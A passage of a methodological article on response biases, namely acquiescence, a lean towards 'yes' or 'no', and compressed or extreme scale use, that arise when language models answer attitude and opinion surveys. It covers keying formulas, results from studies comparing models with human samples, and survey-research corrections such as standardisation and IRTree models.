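| Agreeing with the user, or sycophancy | The view the user has revealed | Change the user's view but not the statement: the answer changes |
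| First-option preference | The top of the list | Reverse the options: the answer moves to the new first option |
| Preference for the word "yes" | The word itself | Use neutral labels instead of "yes" and "no": the lean disappears |

Timoneda's slopes measured agreement with the user, and the shuffling test by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the effect of preferring a letter or position. The habits are hard to separate in an ordinary prompt, because "Strongly agree" often comes first and the user may seem to hold the view in the statement. Each habit also has an opposite. A model may reject whatever a statement asserts, or just prefer the word "no".

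### How much people acquiesce

In his review *Survey Research*, Krosnick (1999) puts the average effect of acquiescence at about 10%, based on several kinds of comparison:

- Across ten studies, an average of 52% of people agreed with an assertion, but only 42% disagreed with its opposite.
- Across eight studies, an average of 14% more people agreed with an assertion than chose the same view in a forced-choice question.
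- Across seven studies, 22% agreed with both a statement and its reversal, while 10% disagreed with both.

The 10-point difference is the gap between two wordings, so the error in either one can be smaller. If acquiescence adds the same amount to agreement with both statements in the ten studies, true support is 47%, halfway between 52% and 42%, and each wording is off by 5 points.

Psychologists have attributed acquiescence to an agreeable personality, and sociologists to deference to researchers of higher status. Krosnick finds more support for a third explanation, that people look first for reasons to agree and stop before looking for reasons to disagree. Acquiescence is more common when questions are difficult and when respondents are tired. Language models don't get tired, but they learn from text written by people, so researchers had some reason to expect them to acquiesce too.

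Acquiescence can greatly inflate estimates of beliefs that few people hold. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and 5% of the others answer "true" to anything. Then 14.5% will endorse the theory, which overstates belief in it by almost half. For a belief held by 50%, the same habit gives 52.5%, an overstatement of only 5%. Hill and Roberts's 2023 study, *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, found that acquiescence inflated such estimates in the United States and China by up to 50%. They stand by this main result in a 2025 correction. Acquiescence was more common among people with stronger ideological views, so it also exaggerated the link between conservatism and such beliefs.

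The evidence on which other groups acquiesce more is less clear. The 2023 study reported more acquiescence among less educated people, but the survey company had coded 14 missing education values as −3105. Correcting them reversed the relationship. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* then traced the reversed relationship to inattentive and fraudulent respondents in the original panel. If one human group acquiesces more than others, its measured position shifts, which affects comparisons with models. According to *Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity*, political scientists often overlook the problem.

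### The keying formula

The effect of acquiescence on a score depends on the direction of the items. An item is forward-keyed if agreeing raises the score and reverse-keyed if agreeing lowers it. On a scale from 1 ("Strongly disagree") to 5 ("Strongly agree"), the analyst converts a rating of $x$ on a reverse-keyed item to $6-x$ before averaging.

Let $w$ be the share of forward-keyed items, and suppose acquiescence adds $a$ points to every agreement rating. A forward-keyed item then scores $a$ points too high. A reverse-keyed item scores $a$ points too low, because

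$$6-(x+a)=(6-x)-a$$

The average over all items shifts by

$$wa-(1-w)a=(2w-1)a$$

With $a$ = 0.5, the score rises by 0.5 points if all items are forward-keyed and by 0.2 points if 70% are. It does not change on a balanced scale, where half the items are forward-keyed and half are reverse-keyed. If only 30% are forward-keyed, the score falls by 0.2 points.

People acquiesce too, so the error in the gap between a model and a human group depends on the difference between them:

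$$(2w-1)(a_{\text{model}}-a_{\text{group}})$$

If the model and the group acquiesce equally, the gap between their scores is correct even on a one-sided questionnaire. But suppose the group adds 0.25 points to its agreement ratings while the model subtracts 0.5. If 70% of items are forward-keyed and 30% are reverse-keyed, the model's score relative to the group's is too low by (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.3 points.

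The formula assumes that items count equally, that $a$ is the same for forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, and that no rating reaches the end of the scale. The last assumption fails for strong opinions. If a model would otherwise give 5 on every forward-keyed item and 1 on every reverse-keyed one, acquiescence cannot raise the 5s, but it can raise the 1s to an average of, say, 1.5, which becomes 4.5 after recoding. On a balanced scale, this pulls the model's score towards the middle, from 5 to 4.75.

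Balanced items also do not correct a measure that compares answers one item at a time, such as OpinionQA's alignment score. Suppose everyone in a group answers 3 on every item, and the model would too, but acquiescence moves half its answers to 4. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 on each item, and the alignment is 1 − 0.5/4, or 0.875. Reversing half the items leaves the alignment at 0.875, because distances are never negative and so the errors cannot cancel.

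### Models that lean in opposite directions

Early tests found that chat models tended to agree with statements. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models (2023)* took each model's average score on forward-keyed items and subtracted its average on reverse-keyed items after recoding. The difference was close to zero for people, 0.6 for GPT-4 and 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Acquiescence raises the first average by $a$ and lowers the second by $a$, so $a$ is half the difference, or 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two models. GPT-4's tendency to agree was stronger than that of 89% of people, but this was not statistically significant.

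Later studies covered more models and found leans in both directions. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models a battery of personality and risk-preference tests. They describe the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ as

$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $m$ is the midpoint, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's true position, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise. The key $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The bias $b_i$ corresponds to $a$ and is negative for a respondent who tends to disagree.

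If $F$ and $R$ are a respondent's average ratings on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items before recoding, the estimates are

$$\hat\theta=m+\frac{F-R}{2},\qquad \hat b=\frac{F+R}{2}-m$$

If a model averages 4.2 on forward-keyed items and 3.0 on reverse-keyed ones, its estimated position is 3.6 and its estimated acquiescence bias is 0.6. With only forward-keyed items, its estimated position would have been 4.2.

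People who agree with "I worry about things", a statement that indicates neuroticism, tend to disagree with "I keep my cool", which indicates the opposite. Among 20,993 people, average ratings for the two kinds of statement had a correlation of −0.82. Among the models the correlation was +0.68, so models that gave high ratings to one kind tended to give high ratings to the other. Across five personality traits, Meyer and colleagues attribute 81 to 90% of the variation between models to response bias, compared with 9 to 16% of the variation between people.

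Those percentages describe differences between models, not the share of any one model's score that is bias. If all models had the same true position, even a tiny bias would explain all the variation between them. The absolute size of the bias is more informative. For the ten proprietary models, it was about equal to the human median on two traits and roughly double on two others. Models leaned both toward agreeing and toward disagreeing, which a general tendency to agree would not explain. The study did not test political items, so a similar bias there is plausible but unproven.

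A model's tendency to favor "yes" or "no" is easier to see on questions with a correct answer. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from statements such as "Savir is probably going to be at the party." They took each model's accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct and subtracted its accuracy on questions where "no" was correct. A model that always answered "yes" would score +1, and one that always answered "no" would score −1.

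The results ranged from +0.84 for the smallest Qwen 3 model to −0.66 for a small Gemma 4 model. Fifteen models leaned towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no", some only slightly. Even models from the same developer could lean in opposite directions, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 (+0.10) and Claude Opus 4.7 (−0.25) did. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning where they could, and the size of these leanings may not carry over to opinion items. Still, a correction estimated on one model could move another model's score the wrong way.

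### "No" in Braun's legal questions

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, concluded that models prefer the word "no" in English. Braun gave five models 37,975 question variations in English, German and Polish. Each question had a neutral wording that named two options, such as "Valid" or "Void", and several yes-or-no wordings. Braun avoided relying on the "wouldn't you agree" wording that Tjuatja and colleagues used, because a "yes" in reply is ambiguous.

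This table converts Braun's English counts into the share of answers that endorse the first option ("Valid" in the example). In the last column, "no" counts as endorsement, because someone who does not disagree that a clause is valid accepts that it is valid.

| Model | Valid or void? | Is it valid? | Do you agree that it is valid? | Do you disagree that it is valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
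| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

The middle columns show a clear move towards "no", but the last column is harder to reconcile with a preference for that word. Such a preference should make endorsement higher there than under the neutral wording, yet it is lower for all five models. Braun reached a different conclusion by comparing the "no" answers in that column with the neutral answers for the second option, although "no" to the "disagree" question means choosing the first. The English counts fit better with a tendency to reject whatever option the question puts forward.

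GPT-4o's answers suggest another possible explanation, a preference for the option named first. It endorsed the first option about equally often when asked whether it agreed and whether it disagreed, and only its answers to the neutral question differed. That question listed "Valid" first, which could account for some of the difference, though "yes" also came first in the "agree" wording.

No consistent pattern appeared in German or Polish. On the Polish task, Llama 3.1 8B endorsed the first option 45% of the time under the neutral wording and 61% when asked a yes-or-no question, while Gemma 2's rate fell from 96% to 73%.

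All the questions involved classifying legal texts, such as deciding whether a clause was void, so applying the result to opinion items is an inference. These classifications have correct answers, and some of the added "no" answers corrected mistakes. When the plain yes-or-no question replaced the neutral wording, GPT-4o's correct rejections rose by 48% and its incorrect ones by 29%. With opinion items, there is no correct answer to show whether the neutral or the yes-or-no wording distorted the response.

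### Yes-or-no answers to value statements and referendums

Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a test closer to an opinion survey. They asked five models to play survey respondents with given profiles and judge 210 value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." The models either gave a rating from 0 to 10 or chose one of two answers. Lu and colleagues counted ratings above 5 as support and assigned ratings of exactly 5 at random.

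| Answer format | Average share supporting the statement |
|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 10 | 74.5% |
| "Yes" for support, "No" for opposition | 60.7% |
| 1 for support, 0 for opposition | 65.7% |
| 0 for support, 1 for opposition | 58.7% |

Support also fell when the models answered with digits, so a bias against the word "yes" cannot fully explain the drop. The models may have had a higher threshold for choosing the supporting option than for giving a 6, in which case both formats could reflect the same underlying opinion. People can shift in the opposite direction. In a study of Honduran households that Lu and colleagues cite, respondents were 13% more likely to say "Yes" in a two-option format than on a continuous scale.

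The same researchers found more evidence of a lean towards "No" in a task about the tone of news headlines. Models called 24.6% of headlines positive when the answer labels were the neutral letters K and L, and 23.2% when the question was "Is this headline positive?" The share rose to 59.3% when the question was "Is this headline negative?" and "No" meant positive. A preference for "No" could explain that rise, but so could a tendency to reject whatever the question suggests.

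Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, asked models to vote on 48 Swiss federal referendums. In the main results, which used the official summaries in German, Grok 4.20 voted "Ja" (yes) only three times and Mistral Large only eight times. No other model's split between yes and no differed significantly from half and half.

"Yes" was the progressive answer in 23 of the votes and the conservative answer in 17. That mix makes it possible to compare a political lean with a general lean towards "no":

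| Model | "No" when "yes" was progressive | "No" when "yes" was conservative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 91% | 94% |
| Mistral Large | 78% | 88% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. Barmettler reasonably interprets the pattern as aversion to change. But voting "Ja" always meant accepting the proposal, so the experiment cannot separate aversion to change from a habit of rejecting proposals or a preference for the word "Nein". Asking whether the existing law should stay in force would help, because a model averse to change should then answer "Ja", while one that prefers "Nein" should not.

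The lean would also affect a political score. A model that voted "no" every time would take the progressive side in 17 of these 40 votes, or 42.5%. It would look slightly conservative only because more of the proposals were progressive than conservative.

### Balanced items and reversed wordings

The usual remedy is to write about half the items so that agreement indicates the opposite position. *Framing the Narrative (2026)* recodes its political items to a common direction and also collects open-text answers, partly because agree/disagree formats may encourage acquiescence. Recoding is necessary, but it only changes the bias on the reversed items from $+a$ to $-a$. The biases cancel only if the two kinds of item have equal weight.

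An analyst can give them equal weight even when their numbers differ. *Only a Little to the Left (2025)* measures agreement with left-wing and right-wing statements separately, subtracts the right-wing result from the left-wing one and divides by two. If acquiescence adds $a$ to both averages, it disappears:

$$\frac{(L+a)-(R+a)}{2}=\frac{L-R}{2}$$

This works for 70 left-wing and 30 right-wing statements, whereas a plain average of all 100 recoded ratings would be off by $0.4a$. *Beyond prompt brittleness (2024)* also adjusts for unequal numbers of statements where agreement indicates support for a policy and statements where disagreement does. For comparison, it simulates models that always agree and models that always disagree. A real model's score is weak evidence of a political position if it is close to the score of either simulated model.

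A test needs balanced items even when its internal consistency is high, meaning that answers to different items rise and fall together. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of this consistency, was 0.85 to 0.96 on the almost entirely forward-keyed tests that Meyer and colleagues gave to models. Researchers would normally take such values as a sign that the items measure one trait, but a model that rates every forward-keyed item high out of habit also looks consistent. On balanced tests, consistency fell to about zero.

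Balanced questionnaires still compare different statements, so a difference between left-wing and right-wing items may come from their content. Asking each item in both directions tests for acquiescence more directly. For rent control, the pair could be "The government should cap rents" and "The government should not cap rents", each in a fresh conversation so that the first answer cannot influence the second. Half the difference between the two agreement scores estimates the model's position on that item, and half their sum estimates its lean toward agreeing.

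The analyst can also replace the agree-disagree format with a choice between two statements, such as "The government should cap rents" and "The government should leave rents to the market". The question then has to be asked in both orders, because the model may prefer whichever statement comes first. Statistical models of response style can also correct for acquiescence, but they require more assumptions about how the answers arise.

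### When a model overlooks "not"

The half-sum can mistake a reading error for acquiescence. Suppose a model favours rent caps and rates "The government should cap rents" at 4.5. If it overlooks the "not" in the reversed statement, it rates that at 4.5 as well. The formulas then give

$$\hat\theta=3+\frac{4.5-4.5}{2}=3,\qquad \hat b=\frac{4.5+4.5}{2}-3=1.5$$

The error makes a clear opinion look like a neutral position with strong acquiescence. If the model opposed caps and rated both statements 1.5, the same error would make its opinion look like a strong tendency to disagree.

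Testing many topics can help distinguish acquiescence from overlooking the word "not". A model that overlooks "not" will agree with both wordings of a statement when it favours the policy and disagree with both when it opposes it. An acquiescing model leans towards agreement whether it favours the policy or opposes it. The two patterns look almost the same if the questionnaire contains mostly policies that the model favours.

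The form of a negation can greatly affect a model's answers. Hasan and colleagues compared "Is it incorrect that…?" and "Is it invalid to conclude that…?" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid". Average accuracy was 52.3% with "incorrect" and "invalid" but 33.6% with "not". Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, while its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%. People often ask "Is it not correct that…?" when they expect a "yes", so the model may have followed that convention rather than overlooked the word "not". Either way, an analyst could easily have mistaken the extra "yes" answers for acquiescence.

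Negation does not explain all the leans, though. When Hasan and colleagues used only questions without negation, just 10 of the 29 models did better than chance both when the correct answer was "yes" and when it was "no". Meyer and colleagues recalculated their correlations using only reverse-keyed items without negation, such as "I keep my cool". The correlations changed by −0.03 to +0.08 and remained positive.

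Wording an opposite statement without "not" avoids the reading problem that negation causes, but the two statements are rarely exact opposites. People react differently to "forbid" and "not allow", for example. A moderate who wants a loose rent cap would reject both a rent freeze and a ban on rent caps, so disagreeing with both does not necessarily indicate a response style.

A test on political items could use the original statement, a version negated with "not", and a version that states the opposite view without a negation. It could add factual pairs, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", to check whether the model handles "not" correctly when the answer is known. If the model gets the factual pairs right but agrees with all three political versions on most topics, acquiescence is a better explanation than misreading. If it agrees with the original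 and the "not" version but not with the third, the analyst should leave the "not" version out of the position score.

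## Extreme responding and compressed use of the scale

Balanced items can cancel a habit of agreeing, but they don't correct for differences in how strongly respondents answer. Suppose two people hold the same views on rent control and take the same side on each of ten statements about it. If one answers only "Strongly agree" or "Strongly disagree" and the other only "Agree" or "Disagree", the first will look more partisan.

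Extreme responding is the habit of choosing the end points of a scale. Its opposite, compression, is the habit of staying near the centre. A respondent who never goes beyond "Agree" and "Disagree" is compressing the scale, even if they never choose the midpoint. Two simple measures of these habits are the share of answers at the end points and the standard deviation of the answers.

### Three kinds of spread

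A claim that a model's answers vary too little can refer to any of these:

| Spread | What the analyst compares | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Across repeats | Answers to one item from many runs of the same prompt | The model gives nearly the same answer every time |
| Across items | One respondent's answers to different items | The respondent keeps to a narrow part of the scale |
| Across respondents | Answers to one item from many simulated people | People with different profiles get similar answers |

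Suppose a model plays 100 people and, for every person and on every run, answers "Agree" (4) to the same half of the items and "Disagree" (2) to the other half. The spread across repeats and across respondents is zero, and the standard deviation across items is 1. If the model answered 5 and 1 instead, the standard deviation across items would double to 2, but the other two measures would still be zero. So a model that always gives the same answer to an item may be using the end points of the scale all the time or never.

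### 37 models in the place of Lithuanian employees

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, compared how people and models use the scale. The human answers come from Šarkauskaitė's master's thesis, for which 263 Lithuanian employees in spring 2020 answered 68 items about their attitudes to change at work, engagement and performance. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including their age, education and position, and how much their organisation was changing. Each model filled in the whole questionnaire as each of the 100 employees.

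The standard deviation of a person's answers across the items averaged 1.19 points, compared with 0.79 for a simulated person. The table gives the figures for humans, the average model and some individual models. The model figures are the human values plus the published differences. The acquiescence column shows how much more a model agreed than people did, in human standard deviations, and is based on forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items that measure the same trait.

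| Respondent | Standard deviation across items | End points | Midpoints | Acquiescence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.19 | 27% | 21% | 0 |
| Average of 37 models | 0.79 | 5% | 38% | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.03 | 12% | 27% | +0.24 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | 0.94 | 15% | 30% | +0.42 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.80 | 3% | 38% | +0.69 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 0.69 | 1% | 50% | +1.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 1% | 44% | −0.54 |
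| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.66 | 0% | 48% | −0.36 |

All 37 models' answers varied less across items than people's did, and the models chose the end points less often and the midpoint more often. Twenty-nine models showed more acquiescence than people, and the other eight, including all six Claude models, showed less.

Random answering would not produce this pattern. It would put about 37% of answers to these items at the end points and 19% at the midpoint. The models chose the midpoint about twice that often, although some of those answers may mean that the model had no basis for an answer, as midpoint answers from people often do.

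The ratio of the two standard deviations, 0.79/1.19 or 0.66, is only a rough measure of compression because the calculation pools 51 five-point items with 17 seven-point items. Someone who always chose the midpoint would answer 3 on some items and 4 on the others, giving a standard deviation of 0.43 with no variation in opinion. Always answering 4 out of 5 and 6 out of 7 would give 0.87. Part of the difference between people and models could therefore come from where their answers fall on the two scales. The end-point and midpoint shares do not have this problem, and they also indicate compression.

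Human answers also contain slips and careless clicks, which widen their spread without reflecting opinion. If a model made fewer of these errors, its answers would look somewhat compressed even though it used the scale in the same way as people.

Compression is probably not the only difference. The models' average answer was 0.49 points lower than the human average. If the models had only shrunk each answer's distance from the midpoint to 66% of the human distance, the human average would have to be about 1.4 points above the midpoint to produce that drop. That would be very high on a questionnaire of mostly five-point items.

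All the items come from organisational psychology, and none concerns political opinions. The models also answered as particular people rather than as themselves. A model might answer more cautiously about abortion than about an employee's enthusiasm for work, or it might imitate the strong language of political debate. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė list political surveys among the replications still needed, so researchers should not use the figure of 0.66 to correct a model's answers to political items.

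### Twenty runs of one statement

The other two kinds of spread are easiest to see on a single item. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 31 of the models answer as the same 30 employees, 20 times each, and examined the ratings, from 1 to 5, of the statement "I don't like changes".

Each simulated person's answers varied very little across repeats, with an average standard deviation of 0.21 points. The averages for the 30 simulated people varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.55, but still less than the real people's answers, which had a standard deviation of 0.83. Averaging 20 runs removes some variation, but adding the run-to-run spread back raises the standard deviation only to about 0.59.

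GPT-5.4 mini was the most uniform, answering 2 in 552 of 560 runs, whichever persona it was playing. Its average of 1.99 was close to the human average of 2.07, so comparing averages would have shown almost nothing wrong.

Gemini 3 Flash had the widest spread across respondents, 0.95, and used all five points. But its answers barely correlated with those of the people it was simulating (−0.10). Its answers closely followed one line of the profile, the relevance of the changes at work to that person. The less relevant the changes, the more the simulated person disliked change (−0.94). In the full human sample, that correlation was only −0.14. A realistic spread can therefore come from a stereotype, and an analyst who checks only the spread will miss it.

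### Asking the models for stronger answers

The prompt is a possible cause of the compression, although the standard version already included a request to use the full scale, because several models had kept to the middle without it in pilot runs. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė then tried two further remedies on six models. One was an explicit instruction to use the extremes, vary like a real person and avoid being too agreeable or consistent. The other was to show the model the complete answers of three real employees, without asking it to play any of them.

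| Measure | Humans | Standard prompt | With the instruction | With three real answer sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across items | 1.19 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| End points | 27% | 4% | 10% | 4% |
| Midpoints | 21% | 37% | 32% | 38% |
| Acquiescence | 0 | +0.21 | +0.33 | +0.18 |

The instruction closed a little under half of the gap in standard deviation and about a quarter of the gap in end-point use. It also increased acquiescence, although it told the models not to be too agreeable. The real answers had almost no effect.

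The instruction to vary answers widened their spread, but the correlations between items then matched the human ones slightly less closely, with the score for this match falling from 0.68 to 0.66. A model can produce more varied answers by moving some of them towards the ends of the scale, regardless of which items people feel strongly about.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė conclude that the gap is structural and does not come from the prompt. Their test does not support a conclusion that strong, because it involved six models and one wording that combined several requests, and that wording did widen the answers noticeably. A model asked to play one employee also should not be expected to reproduce the spread of three strangers' answers. The results do show that two obvious remedies are not enough. If the aim is to measure a model's own position, an end point chosen on request has the same weakness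 as a forced choice.

### Concentration on a single option

Other studies describe what sounds like the opposite problem, in which models put too much probability on one answer. An early example is text-davinci-003, which in OpinionQA usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, so its answers varied very little across repeats.

Later work found that models' answers also cluster across respondents. In *SocioBench*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had models answer as people from the International Social Survey Programme, which covers more than 30 countries, with each prompt describing one respondent in detail. On ten questions about family and health, people's answers clustered on a few options, and the models' answers generally clustered more. Llama 3.3 70B's answers clustered most, while Qwen3-32B's were spread more evenly.

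The evidence is thin because Wang and colleagues show the ten questions in charts but give no overall measure of concentration. They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely words even more likely and may have caused some of the clustering.

The answer format can matter as much as the choice of model. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, gave models check-all-that-apply questions, with up to 500 simulated people per panel. Across eleven combinations of model and questionnaire, 66 of the 128 options received no selections. In a German survey on the most important issues, 23% of real respondents named immigration, but two of the three models produced no simulated respondents who did. When the models instead gave each person's probability of choosing each option, every option received some support.

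The missing answers would be explained if the model always gives the likelier answer. If every simulated German has a 23% chance of naming immigration, for example, none of them would name it. Consistent with this, Doudkin, who works for the company Minds AI Labs, found that repeated answers to the same prompt were nearly identical. The contrast with probabilities is partly a result of how answers are counted, though, because any stated probability above zero counts as support. Check-all questions also have no midpoint or end points, so they provide evidence of concentration but not of compression.

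A model's answers can be both concentrated and compressed, because concentration is how few options it uses on one item and compression is how close its answers stay to the centre over many items. A model that always answers "Agree" to one item and "Disagree" to the next is completely concentrated on each item but never uses an end point. GPT-5.4 mini's near-constant 2 on "I don't like changes" is both concentrated and mild. So text-davinci-003's 99% does not by itself show extreme responding, because the favoured option could be "Somewhat agree" as easily as "Strongly agree".

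### How stretching the scale moves a position

Let $x$ be the position a model would have if it used a five-point scale as people do, and let $s$ be the factor by which it stretches or shrinks every answer's distance from the midpoint, 3. The recorded position is

$$x_{\text{rec}}=3+s(x-3)$$

A true position of 2.0 with $s$ = 0.66 is recorded as 3 + 0.66 × (−1) = 2.34. The model cannot answer 2.34 on a single item, but it reaches that average if it answers 2 on 66% of items and 3 on the rest.

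| True position | Recorded with $s$ = 0.66 | Recorded with $s$ = 1 | Recorded with $s$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.34 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4.0 | 3.66 | 4.0 | 4.5 |

Compression makes a model look more moderate than it is, and a factor above 1 makes it look more partisan. Neither moves a model across the midpoint, and a model that is truly at 3 stays there. Compression also shrinks the distance between models. Models at 2.0 and 4.0 are two points apart, but with $s$ = 0.66 they appear to be 1.32 apart, which could be mistaken for agreement.

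None of the 37 models in the Lithuanian study stretched the scale, so the column for a factor of 1.5 is hypothetical. At that factor, some answers would also fall outside the scale. For example, a true position of 1.5 would become 0.75, but the lowest possible answer is 1.

Balanced items do not help. If a model's uncompressed answer to a reverse-keyed item is $y$, its recorded answer is $3+s(y-3)$, and recoding gives

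$$6-\bigl(3+s(y-3)\bigr)=3+s\bigl((6-y)-3\bigr)$$

A recoded reverse-keyed answer is compressed by the same factor as the forward-keyed ones. Acquiescence pushes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items in opposite directions after recoding, so it cancels, but compression pulls both towards 3.

The average alone can't show whether a model has compressed its answers. A recorded 2.34 could come from a model whose underlying position is 2.0 but whose answers are pulled toward the middle of the scale, or from a model whose position is 2.34 and whose answers aren't compressed. Statistical corrections for response style are meant to separate these cases by using answers to many items.

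### Why means and distributions react differently

Compression moves an average only as far as that average lies from the midpoint. In a group that is evenly divided, shrinking the answers on both sides leaves the average where it was. Here is an invented five-point item on which a human group is divided and a model keeps to the middle:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
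| Human group | 30% | 15% | 10% | 15% | 30% | 3.0 |
| Model | 5% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 5% | 3.0 |

The averages are identical, so comparing only the means would miss that the model's answers lack the group's strong opinions. The Wasserstein distance, which compares the full distributions, is 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 0.70, so the alignment is 1 − 0.70/4, or about 0.83.

The difference in means and the Wasserstein distance are equal when all the answers that have to move go in the same direction. For example, if half of a group answers 1 and half answers 2, and the model always answers 2, half the answers have to move up one step, so both measures equal 0.5. When some answers have to move up the scale and others down, the Wasserstein distance is larger than the difference in means. An analyst who reports both can therefore see when a model's distribution differs from the group's in shape as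 well as in average.

On the item "I don't like changes", 8 of the 30 employees answered 1, 13 answered 2, 8 answered 3 and one answered 4. If we treat GPT-5.4 mini's answers as all 2s, its mean differs from the employees' by only 0.07, but the Wasserstein distance is (8 + 8 + 2)/30, or 0.60. Here the distance comes from the model concentrating its answers on one option, but choosing the right options in the wrong proportions would also lower its alignment score. A low score doesn't distinguish between these cases, so it has to be read together with the share of answers for each option.

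Correlations between items can't be used to detect compression, because shrinking every answer's distance from the midpoint by the same factor leaves them unchanged. It also leaves Cronbach's alpha, the measure of internal consistency, unchanged. In the Lithuanian study, alpha was higher for the models than for humans in 79% of model and subscale combinations, which Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute to the models' narrow range. But uniform shrinking can't raise alpha, so the models must also have answered related items more alike than people do, for instance by giving an employee they took to be hardworking the same favourable rating on every item about work.

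## Whether corrections built for human respondents work on a model

Survey researchers have several corrections for people who agree too readily, avoid the ends of a scale or overuse its middle. In all of them, researchers use a respondent's other answers to estimate these habits and then adjust the score. They designed the corrections for samples of hundreds or thousands of separate people, so an analyst who applies one to a model needs to know what the correction assumes.

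### Standardising each respondent's answers

The simplest correction expresses each answer relative to the respondent's other answers. The analyst computes the mean $\bar{x}_i$ and standard deviation $s_i$ of respondent $i$'s answers to many items and converts the answer to item $j$ into

$$z_{ij}=\frac{x_{ij}-\bar{x}_i}{s_i}$$

Suppose one person answers 5, 1, 5, 1 to four items and another answers 4, 2, 4, 2. After the correction, both have the scores 1, −1, 1, −1, so the difference in how strongly they answered is gone.

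Real differences in opinion can disappear too. If all four items favour rent control, a supporter who answers 5, 4, 5, 4 and an opponent who answers 2, 1, 2, 1 get identical scores. The mean and standard deviation therefore have to come from a broad mix of topics, on which real opinions roughly balance out.

Some models' answers cannot be standardised. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every personality item, so the formula would divide by a standard deviation of zero. A model that answers at random causes a less visible problem, because standardising gives its noise the same spread as a committed partisan's opinions.

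### Style scores from unrelated items

Instead of rescaling every answer, an analyst can measure each style separately. Baumgartner and Steenkamp (2001), in *Response styles in marketing research*, examined five styles among consumers in 11 countries: agreeing, disagreeing, extreme responding, choosing the midpoint, and answering without regard to the items at all. A correction based on such scores has four steps:

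1. Choose many items on unrelated topics, so that no single opinion explains the answers to all of them.
2. For each respondent, compute the share of these answers that agree ($A_i$), fall on an end point ($E_i$) or fall on the midpoint ($M_i$).
3. Across respondents, estimate how the opinion score $y_i$ depends on these shares: $y_i=\beta_0+\beta_1A_i+\beta_2E_i+\beta_3M_i+u_i$.
4. Subtract the part of the score that the styles predict.

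Suppose $\beta_1$ is 1 and people agree with 50% of the unrelated items on average, while a model agrees with 70%. If the other two shares match the human average, the correction lowers the model's rent-control score by 0.2, say from 3.8 to 3.6.

Items differ in how well they reveal a response style. In *Using Item Response Theory to Measure Extreme Response Style in Marketing Research*, De Jong, Steenkamp and colleagues (2008) developed a method that allows for this, and for items that reveal more in one group than in another. They applied it to 12,506 consumers in 26 countries.

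### A tree for one five-point item

A tree model treats one answer as the result of several choices. Böckenholt (2012), in *Modeling Multiple Response Processes in Judgment and Choice*, applies the idea to agree-disagree answers and to refusals, among other cases. For "The government should cap rents", the choices are whether to take a side, which side to take, and how strongly to take it. Suppose a respondent takes a side with probability 0.8, agrees with probability 0.75 if they take one, and answers "strongly" with probability 0.25 on either side:

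| Answer | Takes a side | Agrees | Strongly | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (5) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| Agree (4) | Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.45 |
| Neither (3) | No | – | – | 0.20 |
| Disagree (2) | Yes | No | No | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Strongly disagree (1) | Yes | No | Yes | 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 |

The average answer is

$$3+p_{\text{side}}\,(2p_{\text{agree}}-1)(1+p_{\text{strong}})=3.5$$

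A second respondent who also agrees with probability 0.75, but takes a side only half the time and then answers "strongly" only 10% of the time, averages about 3.28, so a plain average makes this respondent look less favourable than the first. The tree gives both the same position because it estimates opinion from $p_{\text{agree}}$ alone.

One answer reveals only one path through the tree, so the analyst needs an item response model, which estimates the properties of respondents and items together from many answers. In a simple version, each of the three probabilities has its own equation:

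$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\theta_i-\beta_j$$

In the "agree" equation, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's opinion and $\beta_j$ is how hard the item is to agree with. In one of the other two equations, $\theta_i$ is the respondent's tendency to take sides, and in the other it is their tendency to answer strongly.

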